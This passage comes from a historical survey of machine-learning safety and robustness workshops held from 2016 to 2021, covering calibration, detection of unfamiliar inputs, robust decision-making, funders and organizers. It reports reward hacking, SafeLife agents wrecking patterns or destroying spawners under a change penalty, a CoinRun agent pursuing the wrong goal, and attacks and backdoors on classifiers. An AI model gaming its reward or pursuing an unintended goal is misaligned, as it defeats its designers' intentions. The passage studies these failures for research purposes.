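The same T would lower the second group's confidence from 60 to 54 percent, although 58 percent of those predictions are right, so the designer has to choose a compromise value. T also works only for data like the examples used to pick it. If a hospital buys a new scanner and only half of the first group's predictions are now right, the corrected classifier will still report 70 percent confidence in them. Good calibration doesn't make a classifier useful. If half the patients are ill, a classifier that answers "50 percent" for every patient is perfectly calibrated.

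Weinberger also described a conflict between calibration and fairness. Suppose a program estimates the risk of a disease for two groups of patients, and half of each group is ill. It gives half of the first group a risk of 90 percent and the other half 10 percent. Its predictions for the second group are less accurate, and it gives half of them 70 percent and the other half 30 percent. Both sets of estimates are calibrated. But on average the program gives ill people in the first group an 18 percent chance of being healthy, and ill people in the second group a 42 percent chance, so it overlooks illness more in the second group. Without better predictions for the second group, the program can equalize these errors only by making its predictions for the first group worse. For example, it could pick three quarters of the first group at random and give them all an estimate of 50 percent. In findings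 he called "unsettling", Weinberger reported that calibration is compatible with equalizing only one kind of error, and that no method of doing so beats randomizing some of an existing classifier's predictions in this way.

### Inputs unlike anything in training

The organizers gave the example of a network that classifies handwritten digits and confidently labels a picture of a cat as a digit. Calibration doesn't help here, because no digit is the right answer. The network needs a way to detect unfamiliar inputs.

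The simplest detector flags any input for which the network's confidence is below a threshold. Researchers often judge such a detector by the chance that a random familiar input gets a higher confidence than a random unfamiliar one. If three digits get confidences of 99, 95 and 80 percent and two cats get 90 and 60, the digit has the higher confidence in five of the six pairs, so the detector gets 83 percent. Random guessing would get 50 percent.

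#### Confidence that grows with distance

Maksym Andriushchenko explained why this detector can fail, in a talk based on a paper for that year's main computer vision conference. Most networks, like Wong and Kolter's, are built from units that switch off when their input is negative. As an input moves away from the training data in a straight line, units switch on and off for a while, but beyond some distance none of them switches again, and each class's score then changes at a constant rate. Unless two classes tie for the fastest rate, the leading score's margin over the others keeps growing, so the network becomes more confident as the input gets further from the training data. If the lead grows by 0.5 for every unit of distance, a network choosing between two classes is 73 percent confident at a distance of 2 units and 99.3 percent confident at 10.

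Pixels have a maximum brightness, so an image can only get so far from the training data. For such bounded inputs, Andriushchenko and his co-authors proposed a method, similar to adversarial training, that trains the network to make low-confidence predictions on inputs far from the data. They reported that it lowered confidence on these inputs while keeping the original test error, and called it surprisingly effective. Like other trained defences, it is limited because a designer can train the network on only some of the unusual inputs it might receive.

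Madras and his co-authors tried to detect unfamiliar inputs without using the model's confidence. They said that a model extrapolates when the training data don't determine what it should conclude, and they tested for this by estimating how much the model's parameters would change if the new input were added to the training set. For example, if every dog in the training photographs stands on grass, the model can't learn from them whether the animal or the grass makes a picture a "dog". Adding a photograph of a dog on a beach could therefore change the parameters a good deal, while adding another dog on grass would barely change them. Madras reported that the method could identify inputs from outside the training distribution.

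Terrance Boult's keynote was about *open-set recognition*, where a system must recognize known things and reject everything else. A face recognizer at an office door, for example, will mostly see people who aren't on the staff list. Boult reviewed OpenMax, his group's first attempt with deep networks, and explained why such approaches don't really solve the problem. His newer model changes what the network learns so that unknown inputs are easier to tell apart from known ones, and he demonstrated it on small pictures and on faces. He also presented an attack that defeats both OpenMax and open-set face recognition. An attacker who can disguise an unfamiliar input as a familiar one can get past the detector, so a designer who expects attacks can't treat detection and adversarial robustness as separate problems.

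#### Gaps between the data

Four of the talks, including Max Welling's keynote, were about Bayesian methods. A Bayesian neural network keeps a distribution of plausible weight settings instead of the single setting an ordinary network has, and its predictions should be uncertain where those settings give different answers. Calculating this distribution exactly is infeasible for large networks, so researchers approximate it, and two of the speakers warned about the approximations.

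Andrew Foong studied a popular one, *mean-field variational inference*, which treats the uncertainty in each weight as independent of the others. In an example with two weights, the data determine their sum closely but constrain their difference only weakly. After rescaling, the standard deviation of the sum is 0.1 and that of the difference is 1. A mean-field method can't represent two weights that are individually uncertain but add up to a known total, so it has to make each weight nearly certain. It gives the difference a standard deviation of 0.14, about a seventh of the correct value.

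Foong found that the method fails to give calibrated uncertainty between separate clusters of data, which can make its predictions there "catastrophically overconfident". For example, a driving system trained on data from noon and midnight might be overconfident at dusk. An older technique, the linearized Laplace approximation, did much better, but only on small networks.

Jiayu Yao and colleagues compared ten approximation methods on regression and classification tasks. They found that common measures, such as the probability a model gives to the correct answers on test data, can be misleading, and that more elaborate methods don't necessarily give better approximations. The field ranks methods by such measures, so this finding makes the other talks' claims of better uncertainty estimates harder to judge. Subutai Ahmad tested sparse networks, in which most weights and activities are zero,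 on digits, spoken commands and small photographs. They were about as accurate as ordinary networks and withstood random noise better, but random noise is a much weaker test than a deliberate attack.

#### What safety meant in Long Beach

The organizers' description referred to "robust and reliable deep learning" but did not use the word *safety*. That word appears in the title of a keynote by Suchi Saria of Johns Hopkins University, on the safety problems of black-box predictors and ways to make them fail less. She had explained her approach at a conference on fairness earlier that year. In *Tutorial*, Saria and Subbaswamy (2019) described systems that decide bank loans, prison terms, medical treatment and hiring, and wanted principles to help people "engineer for reliability". Andriushchenko spoke of safety-critical systems in much the same sense. No keynote or contributed talk had a title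 or abstract about agents with wrong objectives or systems much more capable than those of 2019.

### Vancouver, December 2019

The Vancouver organizers came from reinforcement learning and operations research, the study of how to make good decisions with mathematical models. They were Yinlam Chow of Google, Mohammad Ghavamzadeh of Facebook, Shie Mannor of the Technion in Israel, Marek Petrik of the University of New Hampshire and Yisong Yue of Caltech. Authors e-mailed submissions of four to eight pages by 22 September, and the organizers promised decisions eight days later.

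In their *Call for Papers*, the organizers distinguished two kinds of safety. A system can be safe relative to a baseline, performing at least about as well as whatever it replaces, or safe in that it avoids certain undesirable situations. They complained that robustness, a term also in the workshop's title, was "becoming an overused term with too many different meanings". They also thought that existing robust methods gave up too much performance to protect against the worst case.

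#### Limits on expected cost

In a *constrained* decision problem, a system maximizes its expected reward while keeping its expected cost, a measure of what it should avoid, within a limit. Suppose a delivery robot can take a fast route, with a reward of 10 and a 30 percent chance of bumping into someone, or a slow route, with a reward of 4 and no chance of a bump. If the limit is 0.1 bumps per trip, the best policy is to take the fast route on a third of trips, chosen at random. The average reward is then 6 and the average cost is 0.1.

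A fixed penalty for each bump would not produce this result, because the robot would always take the fast route if the penalty were below 20 and never take it if the penalty were above 20. The constraint lets the designer state the limit directly, but it holds only on average, and the robot still bumps somebody on one trip in ten.

Samuel Daulton, who was then at Facebook, had a poster at the workshop. *Thompson Sampling for Contextual Bandit Problems with Auxiliary Safety Constraints* (2019), which he co-wrote and which appeared the month before, is a good example of safety relative to a baseline. It concerns a system that chooses an action for each user and learns from the result. In each round the method draws one plausible model of the world, at random, from those that fit the data so far. It then considers only actions that satisfy

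f(x, a) ≥ (1 − α) · f(x, b),

where f is the drawn model's estimate of a protected measure, x describes the user, a is a candidate action, b is the action the old system would have taken, and α is the loss the designer will accept. Say the measure is the share of users who come back, the old system achieves 80 percent, and α is 0.05. The new system may then choose any action that keeps the share at 76 percent or more. Because the old action always passes, the system never runs out of options. The drawn model may be wrong, though, especially early on, so an action can pass the check and still do harm. "Safety" here means that a company's new software doesn't damage one of its other figures by much.

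#### Planning for the worst model

A *robust* decision problem deals with uncertainty about how the world works. The designer lists a set of possible models, and the system picks the action whose worst result across them is best. Suppose action A earns 10 under one model and loses 20 under another, while action B earns 6 under the first and 5 under the second. The worst case is −20 for A and 5 for B, so the robust choice is B.

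The robust choice is still B even if the first model is 99 percent likely, although A would then earn 9.7 on average and B only 5.99. The organizers complained about this conservatism. A system that chose by average earnings would switch to A once the first model was more than 86 percent likely.

Daniel Kuhn of EPFL in Switzerland presented a result about a compromise, *distributionally robust optimization*. It guards against every probability distribution close to the one in the data, and ignores the rest. Kuhn and his co-authors measured closeness by relative entropy, and proved that the method is the least conservative one that keeps the risk of disappointment, meaning a true result worse than predicted, within a chosen limit. That risk shrinks roughly as

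e^(−rN),

where r is the distance the method guards against and N is the number of observations.

Suppose conditions favoured A on 95 of 100 recorded days. The estimated chance of such a day is then 95 percent, and A is the better choice as long as the true chance is above 86 percent. The relative entropy between those two cases is about 0.042, so with 100 observations the risk at the switching point is about 1.6 percent. A designer who accepts a higher risk than that should choose A, and a stricter one should choose B. With the same proportions over 1,000 days, even a far stricter designer can choose A. The designer can therefore be less cautious as evidence builds up, which is much more sensible than always preparing for the worst. But the proof assumes independent observations from one unchanging distribution, so its guarantee does not cover distributional shift.

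Another way to be less conservative is to change the shape of the ambiguity set. *Optimizing Norm-Bounded Weighted Ambiguity Sets for Robust MDPs* (Russel, Behzadian and Petrik, 2019) does this for decisions that unfold over many steps. The usual set allows equal errors in the probability of every outcome, but some errors matter more than others. Suppose a shopkeeper will earn 0, 10 or 11 tomorrow, depending on demand. Moving 10 percentage points of probability from the best outcome to the middle one lowers average earnings by 0.1, while moving them to the worst lowers the average by 1.1. Russel and colleagues calculated weights from the values of the outcomes and used them to shape the set, so that a designer can allow larger errors where they matter little and smaller ones where they matter more. They tested the idea on several problems and reported promising results. Reazul Hasan Russel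 had a poster in Vancouver, but the official list gives no titles, so it is unclear whether the poster was on this paper.

#### Cars, patients and robots

The workshop's website gives abstracts for nine invited talks (NeurIPS, 2019). Marco Pavone of Stanford described a self-driving system that predicts what human drivers will do and has a separate safeguard for when they do something else. The safeguard uses *backward reachability*, which starts from a collision and works out every earlier situation in which another driver could force one. To take a simpler case with a stationary obstacle, a car travelling at 20 metres per second that can brake at 8 metres per second squared needs 25 metres to stop, so the safeguard has to act before the gap shrinks to 25 metres but need not intervene earlier. Pavone's group tested the system on a full-sized vehicle. Dimitar Filev of Ford also spoke about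 driving, and about using hand-written rules to make learned policies safer.

Finale Doshi-Velez of Harvard and a speaker from Cornell discussed *off-policy evaluation*, which uses records of an old policy to estimate how well a new one would do. A hospital, for instance, might want to know whether a program's advice would have helped before trying it on anyone. If the program agrees with the doctors' recorded choice half the time, only one patient record in 1,024 matches its advice through ten decisions. The Cornell speaker presented the best accuracy any estimator could reach and an estimator that reaches it. For processes that run indefinitely under unchanging rules, this result makes some problems feasible despite the shortage of matching records. When the data can't show which of several policies is best, Doshi-Velez wanted people to choose among them.

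Two talks came closer to the alignment researchers' interests. Scott Niekum of the University of Texas at Austin spoke on safe imitation learning, in which a robot copies a person without knowing the reward the person is pursuing. Hadfield-Menell and Christiano had started from the same problem. Niekum aimed for high-confidence guarantees with modest amounts of data from real robots. A speaker from the Technion presented robots that draw a sequence of pictures of their intended actions, so that a person can inspect the plan and intervene before the robots move. That would count as assurance in the three-part scheme from New Orleans, but the speaker's examples were homes and hospitals.

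### SafeLife

The clearest long-term concern in Vancouver appeared in a poster paper, *SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019). It introduced a test for negative side effects, the problem that Amodei and colleagues had illustrated with a robot knocking over a vase. Wainwright and Eckersley both worked at the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that several large technology companies founded in 2016. They thought earlier tests were so small that an agent could pass by learning the particular board.

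Their game runs Conway's Game of Life on a grid of 26 by 26 squares. A live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes alive if exactly three are. An agent walks around the grid, adding and removing cells. It earns three points for each cell it creates on a blue target, one for each unwanted red cell it removes and one for reaching the exit. It gets nothing for leaving the green patterns alone. These are often fragile, and one careless step can make a pattern collapse or grow out of control.

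Measuring the damage is hard because some patterns change by themselves. Wainwright and Eckersley run each level for 1,000 more steps after the agent has finished, do the same with a copy in which the agent never acted, and compare how often each square is alive. A "blinker", for example, is a row of three cells that flips between horizontal and vertical. Its middle square is always alive, and four squares around it are alive half the time. An agent that destroys it has an effect of 1 + 4 × ½ = 3. An agent that only shifts its timing has no effect, since the averages stay the same. Moving a cell d squares counts as tanh(d/5), which is 0.20 for one square and 0.76 for five, while removing a cell counts as 1.

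They used this measure only for testing, because an agent trained on it would learn to protect green cells, and they wanted to find out whether an agent can avoid damage that nobody listed in advance. Comparison with doing nothing has problems even as a test. Wainwright and Eckersley pointed out that a similar rule, applied at each step, could teach a self-driving car that letting go of the wheel is the least disruptive choice.

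*Introducing SafeLife* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019), a post announcing the game, describes how agents behaved after standard training, with and without a crude penalty for every cell that differs from its starting state. Without the penalty, agents on still boards completed their tasks but wrecked the green patterns. One had found that the easiest way to remove red cells is to disturb everything. The penalty worked well when the task was to remove red cells. The agent cleared most of them, though slowly, and left the green ones intact. But an agent that had to build patterns became so cautious that it wandered the board without finishing.

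On boards with a *spawner*, a square that keeps producing new cells, the penalty made matters worse. The spawner's cells also counted as changes from the starting state, so the agent rushed to destroy the spawner before starting its task. It then handled the red cells carelessly, because it had learned in training to give more weight to the spawner's cells than to the green ones. In a task with no goal except to find the exit, even a very small penalty stopped agents from finding it and made them hardly any safer.

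The results only describe behaviour in a toy world, but the spawner case illustrates how penalizing change rewards an agent for preventing change, including change unrelated to its own actions. The two researchers wanted to try better measures next, including relative reachability, which Krakovna had helped to develop. According to Partnership on AI's *SafeLife* page, avoiding side effects has "both short- and long-term implications".

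### People who belonged to both groups

The Long Beach workshop's links to long-term safety came through two of its organizers, Dietterich and Hendrycks. Dietterich had sat on all three panels at the Montreal symposium in 2015, and Hendrycks wanted to win researchers over with interesting problems instead of arguments about alignment. A programme that didn't mention alignment would fit that strategy, but it would also fit a committee with no interest in the subject. Dietterich and Hendrycks continued to organize the workshop, and ICML lists them as organizers of the 2021 edition with Silvia Chiappa, who had helped to run the New Orleans workshop.

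The Vancouver workshop, *Safety and Robustness in Decision-making*, was linked to the earlier workshops through its authors. None of its five organizers had been on the committee of Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild, the 2017 alignment workshop or the New Orleans workshop. But NeurIPS's page for the workshop lists about 80 poster presenters, including Krakovna and Dmitrii Krasheninnikov, who had written with Rohin Shah about inferring people's preferences from the state of their surroundings. SafeLife, a paper by another presenter, defined side effects as Krakovna had, by comparing the state of the world with a baseline.

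On the day of the uncertainty workshop, Peter Eckersley, SafeLife's co-author, was at another workshop in Long Beach, discussing a California law on releasing defendants before trial. Adrian Weller had helped to organize that workshop.

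## What the workshops had in common and where they differed

Thirty-four people filled the 49 committee places across the nine workshops. A dash in the table means that the surviving records give no paper count or name no sponsor.

| Workshop | Date and conference | Organizers | Declared subject | Papers | Sponsors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild, New York | 23 June 2016, ICML | Steinhardt, Dietterich, Liang, Critch, Taylor, Weller | robustness, adaptation, monitoring | – | – |
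| Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild, Barcelona | 9 Dec 2016, NIPS | Steinhardt, Hadfield-Menell, Weller, Duvenaud, Liang | the New York topics, awareness, value learning | 29 | Open Philanthropy, CSER, Leverhulme Centre |
| Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild, Sydney | 11 Aug 2017, ICML | Hadfield-Menell, Steinhardt, Weller, Milli | the Barcelona topics, reward hacking, human factors | – | – |
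| Machine Learning and Computer Security | 8 Dec 2017, NIPS | Steinhardt, Papernot, B. Li, C. Liu, Liang, Song | attacks on learning systems, and learning as a defence | – | Open Philanthropy |
| Aligned Artificial Intelligence | 9 Dec 2017, NIPS | Hadfield-Menell, Steinhardt, Duvenaud, Krueger, Dragan | learning what people want, reliability, fallible users | – | – |
| Security in Machine Learning | 7 Dec 2018, NeurIPS | Papernot, Steinhardt, Fredrikson, Chaudhuri, Tramèr | weaknesses of learning systems | – | – |
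| Safe Machine Learning | 6 May 2019, ICLR | Krakovna, Chiappa, Garriga-Alonso, Trask, Uesato, Heinze-Deml, Jiang, Weller | specification, robustness, assurance | 35 | – |
| Uncertainty and Robustness in Deep Learning | 14 June 2019, ICML | Y. Li, Lakshminarayanan, Hendrycks, Dietterich, Gilmer | calibration, unfamiliar and corrupted inputs | – | Google, DeepMind |
| Safety and Robustness in Decision Making | 13 Dec 2019, NeurIPS | Chow, Ghavamzadeh, Mannor, Petrik, Yue | safe decisions under uncertainty | – | – |

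All nine committees worried about systems that do well in familiar conditions and badly in others. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also reused most of the Barcelona list of threats to robustness for the alignment workshop. The committees differed over the cause of these failures. Those for the security workshops worried about attackers, and the two committees that met after New Orleans worried mostly about a changing or uncertain world. The alignment committee also worried about systems that pursue the wrong goal.

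### The people who came back

Seven people served on more than one organizing committee. Steinhardt was on six, Weller on four, Hadfield-Menell and Liang on three each, and Dietterich, Duvenaud and Papernot on two each. Steinhardt helped run every workshop through 2018 and none of the three in 2019, though ICLR (2019) lists him and Goodfellow among the New Orleans reviewers.

Without Steinhardt, the first eight committees would still be connected, but by few shared members. Weller is the only member who connects New Orleans to the earlier workshops, Dietterich is the only one who connects the 2019 workshop in Long Beach, and Papernot would be the only connection to the 2018 security workshop. Nobody on the Vancouver committee served on any other.

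The two Long Beach workshops of December 2017 are the best test of overlap in people, because they took place on consecutive days. Of the 22 people who organized them or gave invited talks, only Steinhardt and Goodfellow did so at both. Two speakers came from the Future of Humanity Institute, Dafoe at the security workshop and Evans at the alignment workshop. The security workshop's *Call for Papers* lists 13 reviewers, seven of them from Berkeley. Steinhardt was the only reviewer who also organized the alignment workshop.

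Goodfellow was on none of the nine committees but spoke at four of the workshops: one in Barcelona, two in Long Beach and one in New Orleans. He gave the alignment workshop's only invited talk on adversarial examples. In 2019 he also spoke on "Adversarial Robustness for AI Safety" at another workshop, which CSER's *SafeAI Workshop* describes.

Shie Mannor, Yisong Yue and Suchi Saria came to work on safety through their own fields. On the day of the first Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild, Mannor was co-running a workshop on abstraction in reinforcement learning at the same Times Square hotel, according to ICML. Yue and Saria ran one there on personalization the next day. Mannor and Yue later organized the Vancouver workshop, and Saria gave a keynote at the 2019 workshop in Long Beach.

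### How the invited talks divide

The next table counts each invited talk once, by the kind of failure it addressed. The "attacks and shift" category covers talks on hostile, corrupted or unfamiliar inputs, including talks on calibration and verification. The "objectives" category covers talks on how a system gets its goal. The last column counts talks on other topics, such as production engineering, vehicle control, privacy and international politics. The Barcelona figures cover the half-hour talks, and the Vancouver figures cover the six speakers named in the *Call for Papers*.

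| Workshop | Attacks and shift | Objectives and alignment | Engineering and other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barcelona, 2016 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Security, 2017 | 3 | 0 | 4 |
| Alignment, 2017 | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| New Orleans, 2019 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Long Beach, 2019 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Vancouver, 2019 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Total | 17 | 8 | 9 |

Half the talks were on attacks and shift. Five of the eight talks on objectives were given on one day at a single workshop. The other five workshops had 28 talks, of which three were on objectives, by Dragan, Hadfield-Menell and Niekum. Some placements are debatable. For example, Goodfellow's talk at the alignment workshop fits two columns, and moving it would change the totals to 16 on attacks and shift and 9 on objectives. The official records for New York and Sydney list no speakers. Including the 2018 security workshop, which had talks on attacks, law and society, would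 add mainly to the outer columns.

A typical robustness researcher at these workshops could spend the whole day without hearing an invited talk about objectives. People interested in alignment did hear about robustness at their own workshop, mostly because Goodfellow was there.

### Who paid, and what they wanted

The sums were small. Open Philanthropy gave Stanford $6,771 for the 2017 security workshop. Good Ventures, a foundation that pays for many of Open Philanthropy's grants, lists the same grant at $2,539, the figure before Open Philanthropy updated it in June 2020. Either amount would have covered some travel and the $1,000 prize offered in the call for papers. Nobody has published what the three Barcelona sponsors gave.

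Open Philanthropy filed the grant under potential risks from advanced AI, although the first topic in the workshop's call was the detection of spam, fake accounts and malicious links. It gave no reason on the grant's page, but it did for two related grants. One was $100,000 for security research by Dan Boneh and his student Florian Tramèr at Stanford. Open Philanthropy explained that such research probes a model's worst-case performance, which it considered a promising way to ensure that models are "doing the right thing" in general. Boneh was on the steering committee of the 2017 security workshop, and Tramèr helped to organize the 2018 one. The other grant reimbursed Steinhardt and three colleagues $2,351 in technology costs for a study of attacks that a model's designers had not foreseen. Daniel Dewey handled all three grants, so the link between security and long-term risk depended on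 few people among the funders too.

CSER, by contrast, wanted its money to get safety research published. It praised the Barcelona workshop because it "encouraged leading AI researchers to publish on AI safety", and the 2019 SafeAI workshop, which had 22 papers, for giving safety researchers a place to publish. A publication there counted for less than one at a main conference, and some of the credit went to security research. SafeAI's best-paper award, for example, went to an IBM team for a method of detecting backdoors, the attack described in BadNets. This helped persuade security researchers that their work was safety work, but it is less clear that it helped researchers who worked on objectives.

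### Did the robustness research serve safety?

The main reason to see a connection was Goodfellow's 2017 argument that a learned objective has to withstand the agent that optimizes it. The New Orleans panel accepted the connection but warned that solutions might not transfer.

The most detailed criticism came from robustness researchers themselves, including Goodfellow. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) complained that well over fifty papers on defences had studied the same artificial game, in which the attacker receives a random test picture and may change it only within a bound ε. Most researchers justified the game as security research, so Gilmer and colleagues asked which real attackers would face these rules. They sorted attackers by the inputs each is free to submit.

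| What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|
| A given input with a change that nobody can detect | none found |
| A given input with any change that keeps its content | a pirated boxing match, cropped or filmed from a television |
| Anything that looks or sounds innocent to a person | a recording that gives orders to a voice assistant |
| Anything that carries a certain content | spam, malware |
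| Anything at all | a fake face that unlocks a stolen phone |

The first row is closest to the standard game, and it was the only one for which Gilmer and colleagues could not find a convincing case. The usual example was a stop sign with subtle markings that a self-driving car misreads. They pointed out that an attacker could knock the sign over, which requires no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light. The car has to cope with missing signs anyway, because the wind blows them down. A driver who wants to avoid speeding tickets would do better to spray the licence plate with a coating that spoils photographs, since this also defeats a human reviewer.

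The bound is also a poor measure of what people notice. Shifting a picture with a sharp black-and-white edge one pixel to the side changes the pixels along that edge by the full brightness range. This change is far outside any usual ε, yet hardly anyone would notice it.

Gilmer and colleagues tested their point on the best defence then known for handwritten digits, by Aleksander Madry and others, which nobody had broken under the standard rules. They changed only the background, defined as pixels more than two steps from any bright pixel, and the defended network failed every time. They then drew a line across each picture at a random angle, without using information about the network, and the median number of tries before the network made a mistake was six. A person could still read the digits in both cases.

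A defence can even help an attacker who submits ordinary pictures until the model gets one wrong, a kind of attacker Goodfellow later described in New Orleans. Gilmer and colleagues listed 11 papers whose defences increased error on ordinary inputs, including one by Aditi Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang. Wong and Kolter's certified network also made more of these errors, so such an attacker would need about 56 tries on average to fool it, compared with about 93 for their conventionally trained network.

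Scores in the standard game were also unreliable. Other researchers had shown that 18 published defences were weaker than reported, because a weak test attack makes a defence look stronger than it is. One warning sign is a model that appears to resist a stronger attacker better than a weaker one. This cannot really happen, because the stronger attacker could always copy the weaker one.

Gilmer and colleagues recommended starting from a real system with real attackers. Where that is not possible, they suggested testing a model on kinds of alteration that its designers had kept out of training. As an example to follow for the first approach, they cited a study of spammers who misspell telltale words. D. Sculley, who gave two talks in Barcelona, had written it with two others.

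#### Goodfellow's partial dissent

Goodfellow signed the paper but added a section of his own. He did not think that ordinary error was the right guide to security, because an attacker cares whether mistakes are easy to find, easy to repeat and common to many models. He wanted designers to estimate how often an attacker would be present. If a defence costs c points of accuracy on ordinary inputs and gains g points under attack, it is worth having when attacks make up more than

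c/(c + g)

of the inputs. A defence that costs 4 points and gains 36 is worth having if attackers supply more than a tenth of the inputs. For one defence that Goodfellow had helped to develop, the break-even share was 7.1 percent, assuming that attackers obeyed the bound. He also defended research on small changes as basic science that might later be useful for security.

That defence is reasonable, but the results so far did not support Goodfellow's earlier hopes. He had helped to devise the bounded game as a toy problem, expecting that a solution would carry over to harder ones. According to Gilmer and colleagues, the best solutions came from training directly against the bound and did not seem to help with other kinds of change. If a defence does not carry over from one way of altering a digit to another, there is little reason to expect it to protect a learned objective.

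#### What the criticism means for alignment

Gilmer and colleagues wrote about security and never discussed alignment. They came closest when they called adversarial robustness an instance of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being useful once it becomes a target. Reward hacking is another instance of this law.

An agent that maximizes a learned reward belongs in the last row of their table. It isn't given a picture to alter and has no reason to keep its changes small, so the limit on the size of changes, ε, is at least as unrealistic for the agent as for a spammer. They also doubted that real attackers have full knowledge of a model or unlimited tries, since a social media site can ban a person after one bad upload. That objection does not apply to an agent in training, which may get millions of tries because its developers score everything it does. The standard game's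 assumption of unlimited tries is therefore useful to alignment researchers, but its ε is not. This supports Goodfellow's claim that learned objectives must be robust, and it counts against most of the defences being developed at the time.

#### Shared authors

The bibliography of Gilmer and colleagues also shows some overlap in authorship between the two groups. They cited 70 papers as examples of research that treats resistance to restricted changes as security, and at least eight of the 34 workshop organizers had co-written one or more of them: Steinhardt, Liang, Papernot, Fredrikson, Tramèr, Song, Bo Li and Hendrycks. Zachary Lipton and Kamyar Azizzadenesheli co-wrote another of the 70, on a defence that randomly switches off parts of a network. They had also co-written the Barcelona paper on intrinsic fear, which Krakovna counted as long-term safety. Steinhardt had co-written "Concrete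 Problems in AI Safety", but none of the eight organizers co-wrote any of the four other Barcelona and Long Beach papers on learning objectives from people that drew notice for long-term safety.

#### The organizers' own judgements

The organizers responded to this kind of criticism mainly by changing the research they invited. Five months after Gilmer and colleagues published, the organizers of the 2018 security workshop made a similar complaint about narrow threat models on their NeurIPS page. Gilmer joined the committee for the 2019 workshop in Long Beach, whose organizers, according to ICML, invited research on "adversarial and non-adversarial corruptions". Steinhardt's study of unforeseen attacks resembles the test on unfamiliar alterations that Gilmer and colleagues had recommended, although their list included his earlier defence.

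Six weeks after the New Orleans workshop, Krakovna gave the most direct assessment by any organizer. She was pleased with the turnout but did not say whether the workshop had brought the near-term and long-term communities together, which she had hoped it would.

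## What followed from 2020 to 2026

Four tests help to judge whether any successor to the 2016–2019 workshops became a lasting venue, one that researchers could count on being there the next year. It should recur under one name, so that authors know where to send their work. New organizers should take over from old ones, because a series that depends on one person ends when that person gets busy, and Steinhardt had served on six of the nine earlier committees. Its papers should count as publications, which doctoral students need to find jobs. It should also attract both people who study robustness and people who worry about losing control of far more capable systems.

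Workshops often fail the publication test because their organizers avoid formal proceedings so that authors can present early work and send the full paper to a main conference later. A workshop without proceedings may still be a good place to meet people, but it can't offer safety researchers a publication that the main conferences have refused them.

### Uncertainty and robustness at ICML

The workshop on uncertainty and robustness, which met in Long Beach in June 2019, came closest to becoming annual. Lakshminarayanan co-organized it in 2018, 2019 and 2020, according to Berkeley Lab's *Balaji Lakshminarayanan, Dustin Tran and Jasper Snoek (Google Brain)*. The 2020 workshop took place online, and ICML's *Uncertainty and Robustness in Deep Learning Workshop (UDL)* lists 140 posters, most with a link to the presenter's own video call.

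The last edition on record took place on 23 July 2021. ICML lists seven organizers, including four of the five people who had run the 2019 workshop. Jasper Snoek, Silvia Chiappa and Sebastian Nowozin had joined them, while the fifth 2019 organizer, Justin Gilmer, had left the committee and given a keynote in 2020. The 2021 workshop accepted 108 papers, which "do not constitute workshop proceedings", according to its *Accepted Papers* page.

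Many robustness researchers took part. The 2020 posters included one by Hendrycks, Song, Steinhardt, Gilmer and others on the many forms of robustness, and one by Anqi Liu, who had spoken in Barcelona, and Yisong Yue, who had organized the Vancouver workshop. Much less of the work was about objectives. None of the five invited talks in 2021 had a title on the subject, and of the 108 papers, only "Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning", by Jack Koch, Lauro Langosco and three others, clearly did.

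That paper is the best example from these years of a problem that belonged to both groups. Koch and his co-authors trained agents on CoinRun, the running and jumping game that Kenton and colleagues had also used. During training the coin always lay at the far end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end. It could still get over the obstacles, but it had learned to reach the end of the level rather than fetch the coin. Both earned the same reward in training, so no score on the training levels could have distinguished the two goals. The designers' reward was correct, but when the inputs shifted, the agent competently pursued the wrong objective. Langosco also had a paper at the same workshop on a method for Bayesian neural networks, with different co-authors. He worked in both groups, but few of the other 107 papers connected them.

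### Two workshops at ICLR

Papernot and Tramèr, who had organized the 2018 security workshop, ran the next one at ICLR on 26 April 2020 with Nicholas Carlini, Carmela Troncoso and Shibani Santurkar. It was planned for Addis Ababa, but the conference moved online. ICLR's *Towards Trustworthy ML* (2020) lists 16 accepted papers, four invited talks and a best-paper award funded by the workshop's sponsor, Open Philanthropy. The organizers published no proceedings.

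The organizers' call repeated much of the criticism Gilmer and colleagues had made two years earlier. They called robustness to changes within a fixed bound a "toy" problem and asked for work on systems with real attackers, such as malware detectors and voice assistants. They asked whether a classifier would be easier to defend if it could remember earlier inputs, an idea Goodfellow had promoted in New Orleans. They also suggested letting a classifier fail gracefully, for instance by answering "cat or dog" when it can't tell which.

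The organizers also wanted researchers to consider cases where a model's owner is the adversary. Most work on fairness assumes that a company will adopt a fix once somebody offers it. If the company won't, the people affected might have to change the model's behaviour by altering the data they supply. Two of the four invited speakers, Timnit Gebru and Seeta Peña Gangadharan, worked on the social side of data and technology. The workshop connected the security and fairness communities, but none of the five problems in its call concerned systems more capable than those of 2020.

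A year later, on 7 May 2021, ICLR hosted Security and Safety in Machine Learning Systems. Two of its seven organizers, Bo Li and Dawn Song, had helped to run the 2017 security workshop in Long Beach. On its ICLR page, the organizers described the workshop as making "the first attempts towards bridging the gap of these two communities". ICLR had hosted the Safe Machine Learning workshop, which had nearly the same aim, on 6 May 2019. The organizers may not have known about it. They may also have meant something else by safety, since their example was a self-driving car that must not hit pedestrians, which is closer to the constrained decision problems of the Vancouver workshop than to value alignment. In either case, a workshop series with one name would have prevented the confusion.

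The great majority of the 50 papers ICLR lists were about attacks and defences. Three have titles about the safe training or testing of agents that learn by trial and error. One of these, by Hendrycks, Li, Song and two others, was about moral scenarios for such agents. Catherine Olsson, who had been a panelist in New Orleans, was also on a panel here.

One of the two contributed talks introduced RobustBench, a public ranking of defences against adversarial examples. It runs the same set of strong attacks on every defence and counts a picture as safe only if it survives all of them. Suppose one attack fools a model on 40 of 100 pictures and another on 35, with 20 pictures in common. Testing with only the first attack would suggest that the model holds up on 60 pictures, but together the attacks fool it on 55, so the true figure is at most 45. RobustBench made scores much more trustworthy,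 but it also gave researchers a convenient reason to keep working within the fixed bound that the organizers of the 2020 workshop had wanted them to leave.

### Machine learning safety at NeurIPS, 2022

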